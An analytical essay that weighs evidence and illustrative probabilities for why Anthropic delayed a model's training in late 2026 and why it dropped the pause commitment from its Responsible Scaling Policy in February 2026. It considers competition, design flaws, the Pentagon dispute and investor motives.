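Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. In February the company had dropped its commitment to pause, so complying with it can't explain the delay. The work he described includes highly restricted computing clusters, replacing outside software and cleaning training data (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). His reason passes a hoop test, because this work has to come before training or is much more useful if it does. For example, thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them. But a company that was merely behind schedule might be doing some of the same things.

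That possibility is the hardest to rule out. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and be about to use its chips for the later stages of training those models. The company had released new models in September, October and November, so a gap before the next large run would not be surprising. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That may prove right eventually, but five days without a disclosure is weak evidence, especially since few employees may know the whole training schedule.

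Staff transfers are better evidence than the announcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If Anthropic really had raised its standard, the probability of transfers on this scale might be 0.6. If it was filling a natural gap between training runs, the probability might be 0.2, because it would want most of those people back within weeks. These estimates give a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of Amodei's account. The ratio would be higher if the transfers turned out to be permanent.

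Anthropic completed its share sale eleven days before the essay, raising $81 billion, so the delay can't be explained simply by a planned sale. Executives might, however, have decided on the delay earlier and kept quiet until they had sold the shares. The published dates don't show whether they did. If training were to start on 1 January after a delay of exactly six weeks, the original start date would have been 20 November, the day after the shares began trading. A longer delay or a later start would allow other dates, and executives could have made the decision well before any of them. Board minutes would be the best evidence of when they decided.

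Anthropic might instead have wanted to raise its share price. Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. But these figures imply a previous close of about $92, so the price had already risen back above the offer price. The rise also shows how investors reacted, not what executives expected, and most executives would expect news of a delayed product to lower the price. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption were also circulating that weekend, so the delay may not have been the only reason investors bought.

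Amodei denied that a safety or security incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred, caused the delay. Discovering that a model could break encryption would not be an incident in the usual sense, so the denial and the rumour could both be true. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumour, and some experts doubt it.

Critics and staff also applied plenty of pressure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published six days before the essay, drew on more than two dozen sources. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. These events could have influenced the announcement, but some of them may have come too late to affect the delay. Staff fears are also compatible with Amodei's account, since worried researchers may have been the people who persuaded him.

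Politics helps to explain why Amodei publicised the delay. Democrats had won the House of Representatives in the midterm elections, and Lotz noted that power in Washington was about to shift. Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law and presented Anthropic's own measures as a way of showing that it believed in them. He also argued that Anthropic makes other companies safer by setting an example, which only works if they hear about it. Evidence that he wanted attention for the delay would therefore not show that he was insincere about the reason for it.

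Critics have focused on how little the delay would achieve. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he gives more weight to the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research on its successors. If the company kept to that wait throughout a period of rapid progress, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

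Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different effects of the delay. A later launch could lose Anthropic customers even if research continued and dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time. The commercial cost matters more for judging sincerity, because a company that cared only about money would have tried to avoid it. Mowshowitz repeats in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that less obvious circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions, and a gap in the training schedule would be one of them.

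| Evidence on the training delay | Test | Explanation it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The security and data work belongs before training | Hoop test, passed | Higher standard; slightly, a natural gap |
| More than 100 staff are moving to safety work | Moderate evidence, not decisive | Higher standard |
| Anthropic released new models three months running | Straw in the wind | Natural gap |
| The share sale was complete before the announcement | Hoop test, failed by the idea that the announcement was meant to help the sale | All the others |
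| Amodei linked the measures to his proposals for a law | Smoking gun for why he publicised them | None on why training was late |
| *Missing:* the training schedule and chip allocations from before the decision | Near doubly decisive | Higher standard, if the chips were booked and the run was ready; natural gap, if no run was due before January |

The staff transfers make Amodei's account slightly more likely than the natural gap, but only on a guessed ratio of 3. A reader who thinks a company between training runs would readily lend out its pretraining staff would consider the two equally likely. Some evidence that could distinguish them doesn't exist yet. The natural gap will become less likely if the transferred staff are still working on safety in the spring, or if Anthropic extends the delay because its security work is unfinished. It will become more likely if training starts on the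 first convenient date in January and most of the staff return to their old teams.

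## Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic removed its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Outsiders know more about this decision than about most decisions at AI labs, because Anthropic published both versions of the policy, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasons at length the same day.

Five explanations are worth testing. Anthropic may have feared falling behind competitors that would not pause. It may have learned that the policy had design flaws. Its models may have been close to thresholds that would have forced a pause. The company may have wanted to placate the Pentagon, with which it was in a dispute that month. Or it may have wanted to reassure investors before selling shares.

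### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic made the promise more detailed. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training until it had put that security in place and established that it was sufficient. If nothing else would protect a model, Anthropic would withdraw it from customers or delete its weights, though it expected to need these measures only rarely.

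In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the commitments it will keep regardless of what competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It moved one commitment, security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, to the recommendations. But two promises to delay remain in an appendix, and both apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker. The appendix was still in version 3.4 in July.

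Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. An explanation therefore has to account for why Anthropic removed its promise to delay regardless of what competitors do.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, kept the promise and used its escape clause, or dropped the promise. A good explanation has to show both why Anthropic didn't want to pause and why it preferred to drop the promise rather than use the clause.

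### How the escape clause widened

The escape clause set out when Anthropic might loosen its own rules. According to GovAI, Anthropic made a large change to the clause in version 2.0 of the rules, which took effect on 15 October 2024.

| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct could trigger it | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any frontier developer without equivalent safeguards |
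| How great the danger had to be | Imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to prevent | A serious risk to the world |
| Why loosening would be acceptable | As an emergency response | Anthropic would add little to the existing risk |
| What Anthropic had to do | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |

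In 2023 Anthropic had rejected the reasoning behind the wider clause, writing in a footnote that just because other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic did not mention the reversal in its changelog entry for version 2.0.

The wider clause shows that, sixteen months before it removed the pause commitment, Anthropic had accepted the case against holding back alone. A competitor's release in early 2026 therefore cannot have given Anthropic the idea. The clause also meant that Anthropic could already avoid pausing alone, so fear of competitors does not fully explain why it rewrote the policy.

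Karnofsky explains the decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected that if Anthropic invoked the clause, nobody would be alarmed and other developers would conclude that they could drop their own commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. He also thought staff would struggle to work towards the old safeguards and a more realistic plan at the same time. A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic wanted to avoid the public admission that the clause required. But under version 3.0, it must still acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks.

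### Whether the promise was binding

If the promise never bound Anthropic, the company gave up little in February and there is less to explain. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The first RSP did include a procedure for changing it. But in the same document, Anthropic called its ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints", said it expected most updates to be incremental, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

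Critics report that employees went further in conversation. One wrote after the revision that Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. This is one person's memory, recorded during an argument, but Karnofsky's post supports it. He concedes, against his employer's interest, that people easily got this impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Together, the two statements are good evidence that Anthropic let people think the RSP was binding, but they don't show whether its executives ever expected to pause.

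Much of the dispute is about the meaning of "binding". Apart from the escape clause, the promise applied unconditionally while it was in force, but the board could change it at any time. Critics argue that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can drop the commitment when it wants to. The promise was indeed a poor guarantee, but removing it was a real change, because while it was in force Anthropic could not carry on without safeguards unless it broke its word or changed its policy in public.

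### Competition and design flaws

Anthropic's leaders gave competition as a reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the summary of the interview in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Futurism, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training. In the policy, Anthropic described a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast.

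Karnofsky's main reason sounds different, since he wrote that the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. But it matters which flaws he meant. For each one, it is useful to ask whether it would remain if every competitor had to pause too, and whether Anthropic had to drop the pause commitment to fix it.

| Flaw | If every competitor also had to pause | Whether fixing it required dropping the commitment |
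|---|---|---|
| Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold | It would remain | No, Anthropic could have written clearer thresholds |
| Work on protecting model weights may have drawn effort from routine security | It would remain | No, Anthropic could have changed its security targets |
| Anthropic could not build the next level of safeguards in time without stopping development | Stopping would do much less harm | Yes, unless it lowered the safeguards or used the escape clause |
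| Staff felt pressure to find that models had not crossed a threshold | The pressure would be weaker | Probably, since the pressure came from the threat of a pause |

Competitors created or worsened the design flaws that explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Karnofsky makes this point when he writes that slowing down might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure that other developers would do the same. "Competition" and "design flaws" are therefore largely the same explanation, which is that Anthropic thought it would lose too much by pausing alone. Kaplan's remark about competitors is not evidence against Karnofsky's account.

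Learning still played a part, though a smaller one than the phrase "design flaws" suggests. Karnofsky says he never thought unilateral commitments were a good idea, so he can't have learned this from the RSP. But he hadn't expected people to treat the RSP as a hard promise that was so difficult to revise, and he had expected tests to give a clearer warning of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people to make weapons was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

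That ambiguity matters because Anthropic had hoped to use dangerous test results to persuade governments and other companies to act. If the results persuade nobody, a pause achieves less and competitors are more likely to ignore it. In its announcement, Anthropic gave this ambiguity as one of three reasons, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone. Karnofsky adds that the poor outlook for regulation was not new. That outlook can help explain why Anthropic did not expect governments to make its competitors pause, but not why the company acted in February.

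"Competition" can also refer to two motives. Executives may have feared that a pause would let careless developers take the lead, or simply that Anthropic would lose customers to any competitor. Kaplan's remark fits both. Karnofsky writes that crossing a threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", and that he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Harm to the business clearly entered his reasoning, although he says he cares about it because expensive rules provoke a backlash against safety. The public evidence does not show how much revenue itself mattered to the people who approved the change.

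News reports can make the commercial motive look better documented than it is. KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported that Anthropic had blamed shortcomings in the RSP that could hinder its ability to compete in a growing market, but Anthropic's announcement contains no such statement. A researcher who relied on the news report would wrongly record that the company had admitted a commercial motive.

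### Thresholds that would soon have forced a pause

Version 2.2 contained two thresholds that Anthropic's models had not yet reached and the company expected to require much stronger safeguards. One was the ability to give substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and the other was the ability to speed up AI development dramatically. Karnofsky says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the necessary safeguards ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

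The explanation passes a hoop test, because executives expected the thresholds to become a problem. Anthropic also wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which fits the earlier warnings in its system cards.

Approaching thresholds also help explain the timing. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since roughly February 2025, shortly after he joined Anthropic full time. The company revised the RSP that March and again in May but kept the pause commitment both times. In May it still called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". In February 2026 it wrote that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Either the approaching thresholds changed executives' minds or Karnofsky needed a year to persuade them.

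Anthropic had already narrowed a requirement once shortly before it took effect. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 protections, Anthropic revised the security standard to no longer require stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It said the threats did not warrant such protection, which may be right. The sequence is still what we would expect from a company that loosens requirements as they come due, though a single precedent is only weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence.

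Karnofsky's description of the pressure on staff is more revealing. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. His statement could lead readers to doubt the company's earlier risk assessments, but it is not purely a statement against interest, because he also cites the pressure as a reason for changing the policy.

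This explanation depends on the previous one, because a threshold that triggers a pause gives people a reason to rewrite the policy only if they think the pause would be a mistake. Anthropic thought so because of competition, and the thresholds explain why the question had become urgent.

Anthropic adopted a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which may have made the rewrite easier because the company could then remove the pause commitment without changing the document it relied on for legal compliance. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody at Anthropic has given it as a reason.

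### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic released the new policy on the day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it an ultimatum, and some reporters connected the two. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* stressed that the company had chosen the same day. The main dates are these:

- **January 2026.** Hegseth attacks AI systems with ideological restrictions in a speech at SpaceX, as Angelo (2026), in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*, reported.
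- **19 February.** Anthropic sets at least one of the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, according to the date in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.
- **24 February.** Hegseth tells Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February. Version 3.0 takes effect, and TIME publishes its article on the change at 3 p.m. Eastern time.
- **26 February.** Dario Amodei says that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand.
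- **27 February.** The deadline expires.

The dispute began before the ultimatum. Hendrix (2026), in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, wrote on 25 February that it had been going on for several weeks. The Roadmap date therefore shows that part of the new policy existed before the ultimatum, but does not show that it existed before the dispute.

Karnofsky's year of advocacy is stronger evidence, because it began long before January. If the Pentagon had been the reason for the change, nobody would have needed to argue for it in early 2025. He wrote his account on the day of the ultimatum, when Anthropic had a motive to claim an early start, but many colleagues would have known if he had invented it. His account doesn't say when anyone began to draft the change, only when he began to argue for it. A proposal could also have sat unused until the dispute gave executives a reason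 to adopt it.

The content of the revision makes it unlikely that Anthropic was conceding to the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The pause commitment concerned when Anthropic would train and release models, so removing it gave the military none of the permissions it had asked for. A concession should have addressed the demand, so this explanation fails a hoop test. Amodei also rejected the demand two days after the revision (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*), even though Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract, which counts further against the explanation.

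The Pentagon could still have influenced the timing. Work on the change started early, so someone wanted it before the dispute, but Anthropic still had to choose a release date. Executives might have brought the release forward to look flexible during the negotiations, or because they expected the dispute to draw attention away from it. The ultimatum itself probably came too late to affect the date, since a magazine can rarely arrange and edit an exclusive interview in a few hours. But Anthropic could have picked the date in the preceding weeks with the dispute in mind.

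Anthropic's denials provide almost no evidence about whether the negotiations led to the change, because the company would have issued them either way. It told *The Wall Street Journal* that the two were unrelated, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols*, and KRDO quoted an unnamed source who said the same.

### Investors and the coming share sale

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-sale filing in June 2026, just over three months after it dropped the commitment. Such filings take months to prepare, so executives may well have been planning the sale in February. They had an obvious motive to remove a rule that might have stopped the company from training new models for years. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, as Nolan reported.

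The investor explanation therefore passes a hoop test, but an easy one. No published document shows that an investor or banker asked for the change. Karnofsky began arguing for the change about 21 months before the shares started trading, which is slight evidence against the share sale as the original reason. It is weaker evidence against investor influence in general, because Anthropic was already raising money privately.

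A change in wording between earlier versions of the RSP is another small clue. In the first version, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. The nearest equivalent in version 2.2's section on pausing is a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. Investors would have had reason to prefer the later wording, but so would a finance department that found the original promise impractical.

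Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the November pause. Executives chose that pause themselves and expected it to delay training only briefly. Investors might have reacted very differently to a rule that could stop training for years, so the jump doesn't show that they accept pauses in general.

Many of the people who made or defended the decision also had money at stake, and critics complained that few people had mentioned conflicts of interest such as Karnofsky's marriage to a founder. A financial interest does not establish a motive for this decision, because the founders also owned shares when they adopted the pause commitment in 2023, although the value of those shares had changed by 2026.

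### Putting numbers on the explanations

For a comparison in numbers, the five explanations reduce to four that exclude each other, because the thresholds mainly explain the timing and most of the relevant design flaws came from the cost of pausing alone:

- **Cost of pausing alone.** Executives dropped the commitment because competitors would have carried on during a pause. They would have kept it if competitors had been certain to pause too.
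- **Other design flaws.** They would have dropped it even if competitors had been certain to pause.
- **Pentagon.** They would have kept it if there had been no dispute.
- **Share sale.** They would have kept it if they had not needed to attract investors.

The table gives estimates of how many times more probable each piece of evidence is under "cost of pausing alone" than under each of the other three explanations. Each range runs from a sceptic's estimate to a generous reader's. All the figures are illustrative guesses.

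| Evidence | Test | Against other flaws | Against Pentagon | Against share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year | Hoop test that the Pentagon explanation probably fails | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 2 |
| Kaplan and the policy both cite competitors | Straw in the wind | 2 to 4 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Staff felt pressure to declare thresholds uncrossed | Straw in the wind | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1.5 |
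| Anthropic still promises to delay if it leads or if competitors are careful | Moderate evidence | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| The revision left the military limits alone, and Amodei refused to lift them | Hoop test that the Pentagon explanation fails | 1 | 3 to 9 | 1 |
| **All five multiplied** | | **4 to 32** | **6 to 540** | **1 to 13.5** |

The surviving promises to delay deserve their weight because they closely match the stated reason. A company that objected only to pausing alone would still promise to pause when competitors were behind or equally careful, while a company that wanted to please investors would have less reason to keep that promise. The sceptic replies that the conditions are so hard to meet that the promise doesn't constrain the company, and therefore gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it favours neither the stated reason nor the share sale as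 an explanation.

If all four explanations start at 25%, the results are:

| Explanation | Sceptic | Generous reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pausing alone | 41% | 90% |
| Share sale | 41% | 7% |
| Other design flaws | 10% | 3% |
| Pentagon | 7% | 0.2% |

Both readers consider the Pentagon an unlikely reason for the change. They disagree mainly about the share sale, because a company preparing to sell shares could have said and done nearly everything on the list. The sceptic finds no public evidence that distinguishes the share sale from the cost of pausing alone as an explanation.

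The calculation also depends heavily on Karnofsky, who is the only source for the first and third pieces of evidence and led the writing of the policy that supplies much of the rest. The five ratios are therefore not fully independent. Without the first and third pieces, the probability of "cost of pausing alone" ranges from 39% to 76%, and the sceptic's probability for the Pentagon rises to 13%. The upper end of the range therefore deserves less trust than the lower.

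### The case for and against the revision

Defenders of the revision say it made the policy more honest. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, and he would rather companies admitted this early than abandoned their policies in a crisis. Anthropic notes that it could have kept the pause commitment and defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. This is a fair point in its favour, since a company that cared only about appearances would have found the quieter option attractive.

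Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it more closely, partly because they had already thought a real pause unlikely. They welcome the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and they point out that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. They would have liked firmer promises that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

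Their most useful observation is that the new policy changes the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same conduct when everyone can see what competitors are doing. But when the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually is, the old policy favoured caution, while the new one favours continuing.

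Critics object that the willingness to pause was the main point of the original policy, and some say people chose where to work because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. Critics can also use his argument about pressure against him. Staff felt pressure because a finding of danger would have had serious consequences. Removing those consequences should make it easier to report danger honestly, but an honest report may then change nothing.

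GovAI's criticism suggests a further test of Anthropic's sincerity. If the company believed that only collective action could make a pause worthwhile, it should have lobbied hard for laws that bound everyone. Its later record is mixed. The draft bill that leaked in October would have replaced many state laws, perhaps including some stricter ones, while Amodei called for federal rules in a November essay. This is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because a company with purely commercial motives might also want one federal law that bound its competitors.

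### Records that would settle the matter

Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP. The board then approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that can elect a majority of the directors. This procedure is equally consistent with every explanation, so the approval doesn't favor any of them. But several people outside Karnofsky's team had to consider the change, so there should be documents from their review.

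| Record | What to look for | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | When the pause commitment first disappeared | A date before January 2026 would eliminate the Pentagon as the original reason; a date before planning for the share sale would weaken the investor explanation |
| Board minutes and papers | The reasons and forecasts that directors received | Revenue estimates would point to commercial competition, advice from bankers to the share sale, and forecasts about safeguards to the thresholds |
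| Correspondence with the Trust | Objections from trustees and Anthropic's replies | Whether the company gave the same reasons in private as in public |
| Capability forecasts | When leaders began to expect models to cross the thresholds | A sharp change after May 2025 would support the thresholds as the reason for the timing |
| Release schedule | When Anthropic chose 24 February | A date set before the dispute would clear the Pentagon of any influence on the timing |

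Capability forecasts are more likely to exist than some of the other records, because Anthropic promised in the first RSP to make them before each training run, including the chance that a model would reach the next safety level. A researcher could ask for those forecasts by name. Board minutes are often brief, so the papers that directors received before a meeting may be more informative.

The correspondence with the Trust could be the most valuable, because the trustees had a duty to question the change and Anthropic had to answer them. The Trust has since contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but it was written for publication and can't replace letters from early 2026. If a trustee asked then whether the share sale had influenced the decision, a candid reply would better distinguish between the two leading explanations than anything Anthropic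 has published.
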